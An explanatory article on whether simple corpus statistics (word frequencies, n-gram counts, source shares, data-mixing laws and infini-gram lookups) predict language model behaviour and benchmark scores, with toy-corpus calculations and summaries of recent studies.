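# How well simple statistics of training data predict what language models do

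## The claim that a model reflects what its training data says most often

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every piece of text that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models with further training. A model learns its probabilities from a corpus, the very large body of text on which developers train it. This suggests a simple account of the model's behaviour, the corpus-frequency picture, in which the model repeats whatever its corpus contains most of and is good at whatever the corpus covers best. The picture is a family of claims that the number of times words, facts or sources appear in the training data predicts what the model will do.

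Much of the claim's appeal is that counting documents takes little work. If people could tell from the counts where a model will be right and where it will make things up, they wouldn't need to look inside it. Some already use the claim this way. For example, an Emerson College website advises teachers to catch out ChatGPT with essay topics that few people have written about, such as the 1979 film *Norma Rae*.

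### How a model learns to predict

A model reads and writes text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of a word. A common word like "house" is usually one token, while the Latin name of a dinosaur splits into several. To produce text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling procedure picks one. The computation then runs again with that token added to the end of the text.

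Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. At each position in the corpus, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the model) to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant, using example conversations, people's ratings of answers, and rewards for things like a correct solution or working code.

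In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), Kelsey Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into the base version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. GPT-2 continued the sentence with invented details about a president who resigned under fire and did not answer the question, since in ordinary prose such a phrase usually leads to more about the person and seldom to a name. GPT-2 is weak even as a predictor, and larger base models often do answer when the prompt looks like a quiz with a few questions already answered. But even they answer only where an answer is a likely continuation of the text.

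Why should this training pull a model towards counts? The quantity that pretraining reduces is the loss: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the corpus. A probability of 1 costs nothing, a probability of 1/2 costs 0.69 and a probability of 1/100 costs 4.6. Now take some context *c* that occurs N(*c*) times in the corpus, with the token *w* following it N(*c*, *w*) times. If the model gives *w* the probability q(*w* | *c*), this context adds to the total loss

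L(*c*) = − Σ N(*c*, *w*) log q(*w* | *c*), summed over all tokens *w*.

L(*c*) is smallest when q equals N(*c*, *w*) / N(*c*), the fraction of times that *w* followed *c*. Suppose a context occurs four times, followed by "rain" three times and "snow" once. A model that assigns them probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 has an average loss of 0.562. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 raise the loss to 0.655, and an even split raises it to 0.693. A model therefore minimises its loss by matching the conditional frequencies of the corpus, not by always predicting the most common word.

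That result is the best-supported part of the corpus-frequency account, but it assumes a model that can set its probabilities for each context separately. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^47 possible sequences of ten tokens, so most long contexts occur in the corpus once or never. For a context that occurs once, matching the frequencies means memorising a single continuation. Most of what people type into a chatbot never occurs in the corpus, so there is no frequency to match, and the prediction depends on what the model carries over from other contexts, because the same parameters serve all of them.

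### A corpus of five sentences

A corpus small enough to count by hand shows both the strength of counting and the gap in it:

1. the cat chased the mouse
2. the dog chased the cat
3. the cat ate the fish
4. the mouse ate the cheese
5. the dog chased the ball

There are 25 words. "The" occurs ten times, "cat" and "chased" three times each, "dog", "mouse" and "ate" twice each, and "fish", "cheese" and "ball" once each. A word's unigram probability, which ignores context, is its count divided by 25. This gives 0.40 for "the", 0.12 for "cat", 0.08 for "ate" and 0.04 for "cheese".

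An n-gram is a sequence of *n* words, and an n-gram model predicts the last word from the *n* − 1 before it. A bigram model predicts each word from the one before it, so it is the smallest n-gram model that uses any context. "The" occurs ten times in the corpus and "cat" follows it three times, so the probability of "cat" after "the" is 0.3. "Dog" occurs twice and "chased" follows it both times, so the probability of "chased" after "dog" is 1. The probability of "the" after "dog" is 0, even though "the" is the most common word in the corpus. How often a word follows another word can be completely different from how often it occurs overall, and people often switch between the two when they argue about language models.

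The bigram model can also produce sentences that are not in its corpus, such as "the dog chased the mouse". If the end of a sentence counts as one more word, this sentence has a probability of 0.2 × 1 × 1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.02. "The dog chased the cat", which is in the corpus, has the same probability, 0.2 × 1 × 1 × 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.02.

Any English speaker would accept "the dog ate", but "ate" never follows "dog" in the five sentences. Its bigram probability is therefore 0/2, or zero, and so is the probability of every sentence that begins "the dog ate". The usual fix is smoothing, which gives unseen pairs a little probability. The simplest form adds one to every count. With nine words and the end marker, there are ten possible successors, so the probability of "ate" after "dog" rises to (0 + 1) / (2 + 10), or about 0.08, but the probability of "cheese" after "dog" rises to the same figure.

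A model could distinguish "the dog ate" from "the dog cheese" by grouping words that appear in similar contexts. In this corpus, the words for cats, dogs and mice do, so the model could pool them into one class. Words in that class occur seven times, followed three times by "chased", twice by "ate" and twice by the end of the sentence. After "dog", the model would then give "ate" a probability of 2/7 and "cheese" a probability of zero.

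| Word after "the dog" | Unigram | Bigram | Bigram, one added to each count | Animal words pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chased | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| ate | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| cheese | 0.04 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |

The pooled figures are still counts, but of a category that has no name in the corpus. A model has to learn such a category before it can use counts of it. Much of the dispute over the corpus-frequency picture is about the extent to which language models learn these categories, and how abstract the categories become.

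### The bag of words, literal and metaphorical

"Bag of words" began as a technical term. The University of Pennsylvania's *Case study #2*, a page of course material, applies it to methods that use only the relative frequency of the words in a text and ignore how they are put together. Its example is sorting *New York Times* stories into sports and business, a task for which vocabulary alone is very informative. WE1S's *Methods Issues & Limitations*, a note from a project that analyses public discussion of the humanities, shows what the method discards. After the project's software prepares "I like the humanities" for counting, only the word "humanities" and the number 1 remain. In the toy corpus, "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" would produce the same bag of words.

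All modern language models take in tokens in order, so none is a bag of words in this sense. The popular statement of the looser metaphor is a December 2025 essay by the psychologist Adam Mastroianni, *Bag of words, have mercy on us*, which offers it as an alternative to treating chatbots as people. Mastroianni writes that if a backhoe had skin and painted eyes, onlookers would start to wonder whether there was a ghost inside, but this would be evidence only about human psychology. On this view, a chatbot is better understood as a bag that holds an enormous quantity of text and returns words that suit the words put in.

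The metaphor is more than a put-down because it yields predictions about what a bag is good for, based on what went into it. According to a passage that corbin excerpted on the forum awful.systems, a bag filled with data on 170,000 proteins will predict fairly well how proteins fold, and one filled with chemical reactions can suggest how to make new molecules. A bag from the early 1600s could not have produced later science by reshuffling, because "the right words didn't exist". As an example of a thinly covered topic, the essay links to a blogger's test question about who moved a species of *Brachiosaurus* to its own genus. A chatbot got it badly wrong and invented people in its answer.

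A "thinking" model, which writes out reasoning before it answers, later got that last question right when given a fuller prompt, according to a reader's comment on Mastroianni's newsletter, Experimental History. One question is weak evidence, but the amount of text about *Brachiosaurus* had presumably hardly changed, so something besides coverage made a difference.

Other replies address the metaphor itself. Corbin, who admired the essay, objected that order matters as much as content: "Any language model is equivalent to a collection of weighted paths", where a path is a sequence of words. The toy corpus supports this, since moving from unigrams to bigrams changed almost every number while the words in the bag stayed the same. A model much smaller than the set of all paths must also compress them, corbin added, and that compression could produce categories such as "animal".

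A reader at Experimental History also raised post-training, writing that reinforcement learning, or training by reward, guides the models, so they are more than bags of words. Another replied that it often yields just "a slightly more polite bag of words". Piper goes much further than the first reader and credits post-training with almost all the intelligent behaviour people see in chatbots. A reader of The Argument answered that models remain next-token predictors at every stage, and that nearly all their information comes from the base model. An assistant does still produce its text from probabilities over tokens, but that doesn't mean corpus counts still predict those probabilities. Matching conditional frequencies is the best strategy for minimising the pretraining loss, but that is no reason to expect it once developers reward something else.

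### Four claims that travel together

Emily Bender and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2021 for a system that strings together bits of language it has observed. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* argues that this critique of language models is refuted on some readings and still valid on others, and that the confusion persists because nobody defined it clearly. The corpus-frequency picture is open to the same confusion because it contains at least four claims that could be true or false separately.

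The narrowest version of this claim is that, for a given context, a language model's next-word probabilities should be close to those calculated from n-gram counts in its training data.

Another claim is that a model knows more about the things its training data mentions more often. If ten thousand documents mention one person and only three mention another, the model should answer questions about the first person far more reliably. The *Brachiosaurus* question and the advice about *Norma Rae* both rest on this claim. It concerns whole facts and can be true even if n-gram tables predict individual words badly.

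A broader claim is that source shares predict a model's skills and character. A source share is the fraction of training tokens that comes from one kind of source, such as code or encyclopedias. On this view, a model trained on a larger share of code should program better, and one trained on a larger share of hostile forum arguments should be more quarrelsome.

The most ambitious claim is that a model can do only what its training text contains. Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg defend it in *Theory Is All You Need*, which the Vatican Observatory's *Galileo Condemned by AI* quotes at length. They imagine a language model in 1633, trained on everything written up to then. Texts that put the earth at the centre of the universe would far outnumber those of Copernicus and his followers, so the model's output would describe Galileo's view as delusional and would sooner support astrology. They argue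 that when a model's output is true, this is a by-product of people having stated the truth more often than its opposite.

The thought experiment relies on overall frequency, but pretraining fits conditional frequency. After the opening pages of a Copernican treatise, the likely continuation is more Copernicanism, no matter how many books by Ptolemy's followers the corpus contains. Felin and Holweg could reply that this only changes which old text the model repeats, and that it still has no way to determine who is right. That is a serious point, but it concerns evidence and reasoning and no longer depends on which view is most common in the corpus.

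Critics of the claim point to models' success on new problems. In a Hacker News discussion of *Bag of words, have mercy on us*, the commenter tibbar noted that models now solve new problems from the mathematics and programming olympiads. Another commenter, Kim_Bruning, had asked Claude for working code for invented processor designs and found the result hard to explain as retrieval. Defenders can reply that the training data contained similar problems, but tibbar argued that this is true only "for a very, very abstract definition of training data". The claim becomes untestable if any success counts as proof that the training data contained the answer.

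A related view entails none of the four. In *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Three-Toed Sloth, 2025), Cosma Shalizi describes language models as a new form of information retrieval rather than as minds, in line with an article in *Science* that Shalizi wrote with Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik and James Evans. One can accept this description and still doubt that how often a fact appears in the training data determines whether the model retrieves it.

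### What a fair test needs

Anyone testing the claim has to specify the statistic before seeing the results, for the reason tibbar gives. They also need a baseline, a cruder rule for the statistic to beat. On text like the toy corpus, for example, a table of counts that predicts 40 per cent of the words does no better than a rule that always guesses "the".

The test must also use held-out data, meaning text that was not used in the counting or the training. A table built from five sentences will look excellent when tested on those same five. Held-out data is hard to find for real models because the training corpus may include much of the public web, and a supposedly new exam question may have a near-copy in it.

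Separating correlation from the effect of changing the data is harder still. Facts that many documents mention also tend to be simpler than obscure ones and to appear in more varied wording. If models know them better, the number of mentions may be the cause or only a correlate. Researchers can test this directly by adding or removing data, retraining the model and comparing the results. This is quick in the toy corpus, where adding the sentence "the dog ate the bone" raises the bigram probability of "ate" after "dog" from 0 to 1/3. For a large model, every such comparison requires another training run.

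Researchers therefore also use methods that work on existing models. Data attribution scores training examples by how much they contributed to a given output. One way to do this is with influence functions, which estimate the effect of giving one example slightly more or less weight. Attribution can show that an answer depends on documents that never state it. A linear probe is a simple linear model trained to predict some property, such as the position of a piece in a board game, from another model's internal activations, the numbers that model computes while making a prediction. A probe can show that a model keeps track of information that word counts don't capture.

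## Word counts, source shares and benchmark scores

Word frequency is the simplest statistic of a corpus, and it clearly affects a model's probabilities. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) reports the log-probability per word that base models assigned to grammatical English sentences, some built from common words and some from rare ones. The log-probability fell in every model as the words got rarer, by an average of 2.58 between the sentences with the most common words and those with the rarest. The rank correlation between word frequency and log-probability was at least 0.979, where 1 means the two orderings are identical.

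Pretraining would produce this result even in a model that had learned only unigram probabilities. A stronger claim is that word counts predict a model's benchmark scores. This is one form of the broader claim that the make-up of a corpus predicts a model's skills, which researchers have tested with both single words and whole sources.

### The overlap between a corpus and a test

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, measure how closely a corpus matches a benchmark by comparing their word frequencies. Their measure is unigram cross-entropy, or UCE:

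UCE(Q, P) = − Σ Q(*w*) log₂ P(*w*), summed over all words *w* in the benchmark.

Q(*w*) is the word *w*'s share of all words in the benchmark, and P(*w*) is its share of all words in the corpus. The logarithm has base 2, so the result is in bits. A low value means the most frequent words in the benchmark are also common in the corpus.

Suppose a science quiz uses only three words. "Water" makes up half of its text, and "heat" and "rock" make up a quarter each. Suppose also that there are two corpora, one from a geology textbook and one from music reviews.

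| | water | heat | rock | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz (Q) | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | |
| Textbook (P) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.75 bits |
| Music reviews (P) | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/4 | 0.5 × 3 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.25 × 0.415 = 2.35 bits |

A corpus with the same proportions as the quiz would have a UCE of 1.5 bits, the lowest possible. The textbook is 0.25 bits above this minimum and the music reviews are 0.85 bits above. Another quiz would have its own minimum, so UCE can rank corpora against one benchmark but can't rank benchmarks against each other. The formula also treats every "rock" alike, even though the word refers to music in the reviews.

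Earlier studies of this kind mostly used finished models, which differ in much more than their training text. Kim and colleagues instead trained their own models from scratch, with the same recipe for every corpus. The models had about 400 million, 1.33 billion and 3.36 billion parameters. The text came from four English corpora collected from the web: OpenWebText, C4, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, whose compilers selected for educational pages. OpenWebText was large enough only for the smallest model. The team then tested the models on ten benchmarks, without putting worked examples in the prompt. The largest models gave these results on three of them:

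| Benchmark | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 11.19 bits, 73.7% | 11.55 bits, 70.2% | 11.65 bits, 60.8% |
| SWAG (what happens next in a scene) | 11.41 bits, 49.4% | 11.10 bits, 52.8% | 11.24 bits, 50.9% |
| HellaSwag (how a description of an everyday activity continues) | 11.21 bits, 46.6% | 11.06 bits, 48.5% | 11.04 bits, 49.0% |

On each benchmark, the corpus with the lowest UCE produced the most accurate model, and this was a different corpus each time. If some corpora were better overall, the same one should have produced the most accurate model on every benchmark. The corpora differ in how common the benchmark words are, but almost all of those words occur in every corpus, so missing words don't explain the results.

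Kim and colleagues also tested whether other measures of overlap worked as well as UCE. In this comparison, UCE ranked the three corpora correctly on all nine benchmarks. Cross-entropy computed from pairs of words did so on seven, and TF-IDF, a weighting from search engines that favours distinctive words, did so on one.

The nine-out-of-nine result is weaker evidence than it sounds. Five of the nine benchmarks rank the corpora in the same order, so there were only three different orderings to predict. On one of those five, MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, all three models scored close to the 25 per cent that guessing would give. Adding the fourth corpus also produces an exception. Among the smallest models, OpenWebText had a slightly lower UCE on SWAG than C4 did, but its model scored lower, at 40.4 per cent against 41.5. The two UCE values differed by less than 0.02 bits, which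 is probably too small a difference for the measure to be reliable.

### Raising the overlap on purpose

Corpora differ in age, subject and style as well as in word frequencies, and any of these could explain the scores. Kim and colleagues therefore varied the overlap within a single corpus. They pooled the words of seven benchmarks, mostly about science and everyday situations, into one target. They then calculated how much removing each document from the corpus would change UCE and ranked the documents by the result. They trained models of 1.34 billion parameters on the best-matching 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of the documents, or on all of them. They used 70 billion training tokens for every model and repeated each run with three random seeds.

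On DCLM, accuracy on the seven target benchmarks rose in nearly a straight line as UCE fell, by about 14 percentage points per bit. A whole bit is a very large change, since keeping only the best-matching fifth of DCLM lowered UCE by just a quarter of a bit or so and raised accuracy by about 4 points. On FineWeb-Edu, accuracy rose by about 8 points per bit, and most of the gain came from discarding the worst-matching fifth of the documents.

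Four other benchmarks, which the filter did not target, showed no such trend in either corpus, so filtering for the target's words did not simply select documents that were better in general.

Leaked test questions could also have produced the gains, because a document that contains a benchmark question shares words with the benchmark. The team searched samples of the corpora for 13-word sequences that also appear in the benchmarks. For nine of twelve benchmarks, fewer than 0.3 per cent of the questions had a match. When the team removed the matching documents from DCLM and trained again, 3.40 points of a 4.13-point gain remained.

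This is good evidence that choosing documents by their words changes a model's scores, but weaker evidence that the words themselves cause the change. A document with the vocabulary of a school science quiz probably also explains some school science, so the filter selects facts along with words. Kim and colleagues suggest repeating the study with paraphrased text. If the same facts helped as much in different words, word frequency would be only a marker for those facts. The filter also used the benchmarks' own words, so the team calls the gains an upper bound.

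The largest model in the study, with 30 billion parameters, normally trained on about 2 trillion tokens of mixed text in its second stage. Training instead on 200 billion tokens, with the web part of the mixture filtered by UCE, raised its MMLU score from 71.2 to 74.3 per cent, compared with 75.6 for the full mixture. But the comparison doesn't include a randomly chosen subset of the same size, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the overlap in words.

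### Why multiple choice suits word counts

These benchmarks test a base model by comparing probabilities rather than by having it write an answer. The testing program adds each option to the question, has the model compute the probability of the resulting text, and records the most probable option as the model's choice. Anything that makes a word more probable can therefore change the score.

A question might ask which material conducts electricity, with "graphite" and "wood" as the options. "Graphite" is the rarer word, so suppose its log-probability is 4 lower than that of "wood" before the model sees the question. If the question raises "graphite" by 3 and leaves "wood" unchanged, "wood" still wins by 1, even though the model has connected graphite with electricity. Training on a corpus that used "graphite" three times as often might raise its starting log-probability by the logarithm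 of 3, about 1.1. The model would then answer correctly without having learned anything more about electricity. Many benchmarks correct for answer length, but that doesn't remove the rarer word's disadvantage.

Chatbot users get a written answer, often after the model has written out some reasoning, and the same handicap may not apply. Kim and colleagues leave open whether the effect of word frequencies survives post-training. Their one experiment with generated text found a small effect. It used speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts a few tokens and a large model checks them. The team sent each prompt to whichever of three specialised drafters had the training corpus with the lowest UCE for that prompt. The average accepted stretch was 1.550 tokens, compared with 1.534 for a single general drafter.

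In *Lexical Popularity* (2026), Elena Sofia Ruzzetti, Fabio Massimo Zanzotto and Tommaso Caselli compared word frequency across questions for a single model at a time. As Kim and colleagues summarise it, models tended to do better on test items whose words are more popular. The UCE experiments instead kept the questions the same and varied the corpus. The two designs have different limitations. A correlation across questions can't rule out the possibility that questions in common words are simply easier.

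Kim and colleagues list three kinds of test that UCE does not predict, which are grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English. The failure is clearest for grammar. The benchmark BLiMP pairs a grammatical sentence with a nearly identical ungrammatical one and checks which the model gives the higher probability. DCLM had the lowest UCE on BLiMP but by far the worst score, 61.0 per cent, while C4 and FineWeb-Edu reached 80.5 and 80.9. This fits the explanation for multiple-choice tests. The two sentences share most of their words, so a rare word lowers both probabilities by about the same amount, and the remaining difference depends on word order and agreement.

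The other two are less informative. On MathQA, a test of arithmetic word problems, every model scored near the 20 per cent expected from guessing, so there was no meaningful ranking for a statistic to predict. The team also compared scores on French, Spanish, German, Chinese and Arabic versions of a test of physical common sense. French had the lowest UCE and the lowest score, but by the team's own rule UCE values cannot be compared across languages, because each language is in effect a separate benchmark with its own minimum. The scores, between 46 and 58 per cent, were also close to chance.

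### Predicting loss from the mixture

Developers usually set the share of training data that comes from each source, and seldom choose documents by their word counts alone. A data-mixing law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from these shares.

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixing Laws*, began with two sources from the Pile, a public corpus that combines many collections. One was code from GitHub and the other was Pile-CC, the Pile's general web text. They trained models of 70 million and 160 million parameters on five mixtures, from a quarter code to three quarters code. Part of the loss stays the same whatever the mixture. After they subtracted it, the logarithm of the remaining loss on each source fell in a straight line as that source's share rose. The law for any number of sources extends this:

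L*ᵢ* = c*ᵢ* + k*ᵢ* exp(t*ᵢ*₁r₁ + t*ᵢ*₂r₂ + … + t*ᵢ*ₘrₘ)

L*ᵢ* is the loss on new text from source *i*, and r₁ to rₘ are the shares of the *m* sources in the training data. The constant c*ᵢ* is the part of the loss that changing the mixture cannot remove, and k*ᵢ* scales the rest. Each coefficient t*ᵢⱼ* describes how training on source *j* affects the loss on source *i*, with a negative value meaning that it lowers the loss.

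An example with invented numbers for code shows how a fit works. The unavoidable loss is 1.0, and the total loss is 2.0 when code makes up 25 per cent of the mixture and 1.8 when it makes up 50 per cent. The excess over the unavoidable loss therefore falls from 1.0 to 0.8. In an exponential law, each additional 25 percentage points of code multiplies that excess by 0.8. This gives L = 1.0 + 1.25 exp(−0.89r), where L is the total loss and r is the fraction of code in the mixture. The predicted loss for a mixture with 75 per cent code is 1.64, which could be tested by training a model on that mixture.

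Ye and colleagues ran this kind of test on mixtures of code, books and web text. They fitted the law to 24 mixtures and used it to predict the losses for eight others. The last column below gives the error from always guessing the midpoint between the highest and lowest losses seen in fitting.

| Loss on | Average error of the law | Average error of the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Code (GitHub) | 0.037 | 0.876 |
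| Books (Books3) | 0.007 | 0.133 |
| Web text (Pile-CC) | 0.008 | 0.105 |

The law removes more than 90 per cent of the error on each source. The last column shows that the loss on code varied several times as much across mixtures as the loss on books or web text, so the share of code in a mixture greatly affected how well the model predicted code. A model can learn much of what it needs for web text from books, and vice versa, but neither contains much code.

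Source shares are therefore much better predictors than the popular version of the claim suggests, provided that the prediction uses all of them. A source's own share is often not enough. *RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) plotted the loss on each of 17 Pile sources against that source's share. The points lay close to a simple curve for a collection of generated mathematics problems, which resembles nothing else in the corpus. For most of the other sources, including web text, the points were too scattered to predict the loss from the share.

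RegMix itself does without a theoretical formula. Liu and colleagues trained 512 proxy models, small and cheap stand-ins for the model they really wanted, each with a million parameters and its own random mixture. They then fitted a regression that predicts a loss *y* from the shares. In its simplest version, this is

y = ω₀ + ω₁x₁ + … + ωₙxₙ + ε,

where the *x* values are the shares, the ω values are fitted weights and ε is the error. A more flexible version uses decision trees, which can capture a source that helps only in combination with another. The team tested both on 64 models a thousand times larger, trained on mixtures that the regression had not seen. The rank correlation between predicted and actual loss on web text was 0.88 for the simple version and 0.97 for the trees. All 512 proxies together used about 2 per cent of the computation needed to train one of the larger models.

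### Which sources help with which skills

Some results are unsurprising. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, the educational pages of FineWeb-Edu produced the best scores in school science, and the broader web text of C4 did so on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of practical physical knowledge.

Liu and colleagues compared 64 models with a billion parameters each and found that loss on Pile-CC best predicted scores on most benchmarks. Its correlation with HellaSwag scores was close to 1. They had expected loss on Wikipedia to be the best predictor, partly because several benchmarks draw on Wikipedia. Developers have long treated Wikipedia as especially good training text, and the makers of GPT-3 deliberately repeated it in training.

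That result concerns the loss on web text, not the share of web text in training, but a direct comparison also favours web text. A model trained only on the web text in Pile-CC averaged 46.8 per cent over 14 benchmarks, while one trained on the mixture chosen by the Pile's creators averaged 45.1. On HellaSwag, they scored 44.1 and 37.4. RegMix's own mixture did slightly better than Pile-CC alone, averaging 47.3.

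Liu and colleagues attribute the value of web text to its variety. The UCE results suggest that sharing vocabulary with the benchmarks also helps. HellaSwag describes everyday activities, so its vocabulary is presumably closer to ordinary web pages than to an encyclopedia. If so, the finding depends partly on the choice of benchmarks, and tests heavy in specialist knowledge might favour other sources.

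Another surprise in the simple regression was that a larger share of PhilPapers, a small collection of philosophy papers, went with a lower loss on every other source. The philosophy papers may not have caused the lower loss. The random mixtures roughly followed the size of each source, so few of them can have contained much PhilPapers, and its effect was estimated from a narrow range of shares.

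How much the mixture matters also depends on the skill. Among the 64 models, the best and worst differed by 14.6 points on LAMBADA, where models predict the last word of a passage, and by 10.4 on HellaSwag, but by only 1.5 on Social IQA, a test of reasoning about social situations. Averaged over all the benchmarks, the best model scored 47.9 and the worst 43.7. These benchmarks measure skills, and separate experiments examine whether sources also shape a model's values.

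### Whether the predictions hold for larger models

RegMix assumes that if one mixture is better than another for a small model, it is also better for a large one, which Liu and colleagues call rank invariance. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, describes two kinds of law with different implications for this assumption. In one, the mixture only changes the level towards which the loss falls, so the best mixture is the same at every size. In the other, the mixture also affects how quickly the loss falls as models and corpora grow. The curves for two mixtures can then cross, so the mixture that is better for small models can be worse for large ones.

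Recent tests of proxies have found weaker correlations than the original 0.97. *Olmix* (2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.73 between models with a million parameters, the size used in *RegMix*, and models with a billion. Proxies with at least 15 million parameters reached about 0.89. These figures don't directly contradict the earlier one, because *RegMix* predicted the loss on web text alone, which may be easier to predict than the average loss *Olmix* used.

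How well a proxy predicts also depends on how it is trained. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) draws on more than 20,000 training runs. The correlation between small and large models' rankings of datasets was below 0.75 when the small models used the usual learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and above 0.92 when they used a much smaller one. Some apparent failures of rank invariance therefore came from how researchers trained the small models. But *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) warns that tiny proxies tend to become inaccurate for mathematics and code, because they have not trained enough to learn those skills.

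Short trial runs can also mislead because they repeat data less than the full run does. *Repetition Mismatch* (Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues, 2026) mixed web text with WikiText, a set of good Wikipedia articles containing about 117 million tokens. If WikiText makes up 10 per cent of a run of 8 billion tokens, the model reads it nearly seven times. In a trial one sixteenth as long, with the same share, the model reads less than half of it. Earlier work had found that up to about four readings are nearly as good as new text and that further readings help less and less. The short trial therefore makes WikiText look more valuable than it will be in the full run.

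For a model of 1.17 billion parameters, a single short trial missed the best share of web text by 85 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues then shrank WikiText in step with the trial, so that the model read each article as often as it would in the full run, and the error fell to 10 points. The same correction made the prediction worse for their smallest model, which had 30 million parameters. They also judged every mixture only by its loss on the high-quality source. Still, the main result shows that a source's share is an incomplete statistic, because 10 per cent of fresh text has a different effect from 10 per cent of text read for the seventh time. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) likewise found that a formula treating all tokens as interchangeable could not describe how the loss changed.

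Newer laws include scale in the formula. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) predicts the loss from the number of parameters, the number of tokens and the source shares together. The paper reports that the law, fitted to a few small runs, also gave accurate predictions for larger models and new mixtures, including in models trained on images. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) points out that the law by Ye and colleagues has no term for model size and so can't predict the loss of larger models by itself. Mixtures chosen with the capacity-aware law gave higher benchmark accuracy than those from competing methods in models of up to 55 billion parameters, of which 1.2 billion are active per token. A good formula can still fail if its coefficients are badly estimated, as Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) found for several earlier methods in *Aioli*.

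*Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (Dai and Zheng, 2026) offers a theory of why one source's share of the training data affects the loss on another. Dai and Zheng assume that predicting text requires many separate skills, a few very common and most rare. Sources share the common ones, such as basic grammar, but each has its own rare ones. A model has room for a limited number of skills and learns the most frequent first. If developers add more code, rare programming skills become more frequent in the mixture and can push out rare skills from law or medicine. Larger models have room for more of all these rare skills, so the best mixture can change with size. With coefficients fitted only to smaller models, Dai and Zheng used the theory to pick effective mixtures for larger ones. The theory needed fewer coefficients than earlier laws.

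In this theory, frequency still determines what a model learns, but it is the frequency of skills. Like the class of animal words in the five-sentence corpus, these skills have no label in the text, so nobody can count them directly. Dai and Zheng have to infer the distribution of skills from the losses of trained models.

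## Word sequences and next-word prediction

Unlike unigram cross-entropy and source shares, n-gram counts reflect word order, at least over short stretches. The narrowest version of the corpus-frequency picture is that these counts closely match a model's next-word probabilities. Researchers can now test this with counts from trillions of tokens.

### Why counts run out

An n-gram model counts which words followed the previous *n* − 1 words in the corpus, so with a small *n* it ignores most of the preceding text. In an example from *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a 3-gram model continues "London is the biggest city in" using only "city in", which leaves out "London", the one word that points to England.

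As *n* increases, a corpus soon contains only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of *n* tokens. Language models typically have vocabularies of 30,000 to 100,000 tokens, according to *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026). With 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, possible sequences of five. A corpus of 5 trillion tokens can contain at most 5 trillion of them, about one in 60 billion. Most of the missing sequences are gibberish, but many are ordinary English. Searching the web for the exact wording of a newly written sentence usually finds nothing. Until recently, researchers therefore seldom used an *n* above five.

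The usual remedy is backoff. If a sequence never occurs in the corpus, the model drops the earliest word of the context and tries again, going down to the unigram probability if necessary. One popular version, called "stupid backoff", also multiplies the estimate by 0.4 for each word it drops. In the five-sentence corpus about cats and dogs, a 3-gram model with stupid backoff gives these scores to words after "the dog":

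| Next word | Longest sequence found | Score |
|---|---|---|
| chased | the dog chased | 2/2 = 1 |
| the | the | 0.4 × 0.4 × 10/25 = 0.064 |
| ate | ate | 0.4 × 0.4 × 2/25 = 0.013 |
| cheese | cheese | 0.4 × 0.4 × 1/25 = 0.006 |

The scores add up to more than 1, so they aren't true probabilities. A worse problem is that "the dog the" scores five times as high as "the dog ate", because when the corpus contains none of the longer sequences, the score depends only on word frequency. This happens less often with a large corpus, which contains most ordinary pairs and triples of words.

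### Looking up sequences of any length

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) removed the limit on *n*. A table of all the 5-grams in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would take 28 terabytes, and tables for longer sequences would be far larger. Their program instead searches the corpus using a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there.

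In the toy corpus, "the cat", "the cat ate the fish" and "the cat chased the mouse" are next to each other in the sorted list, so the program can count "the cat" by finding only the first and last of these entries. Each comparison with the middle of the remaining list rules out half of it, so finding a place among a trillion entries takes about 40 comparisons. A count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. The full index covers 5 trillion tokens. Xu, Liu and colleagues have since designed a more compact index for even larger collections, described in *Infini-gram mini*.

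Infini-gram predicts the next token by finding the longest ending of the prompt that occurs in the corpus and counting the tokens that follow it there. If the corpus contains the last nine tokens of a prompt but not the last ten, infini-gram acts as a 10-gram model.

Liu and colleagues tested infini-gram on held-out documents from the Pile, using counts from the Pile's training set of about 360 billion tokens. They first removed training documents that overlapped heavily with the test documents. They counted a prediction as correct if the actual next token received a probability above 0.5. Infini-gram was correct for 47 per cent of tokens, compared with 29 per cent for a 5-gram model. Infini-gram's accuracy was above 75 per cent when it could match at least 15 tokens of context.

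Infini-gram was good at finishing long words such as "hippopotamus", common phrases, and names such as "Trinity College" once it had the first few letters. It was poor at recalling facts, such as the first token of a name, probably because the matching stretch of text often leaves out what the passage is about.

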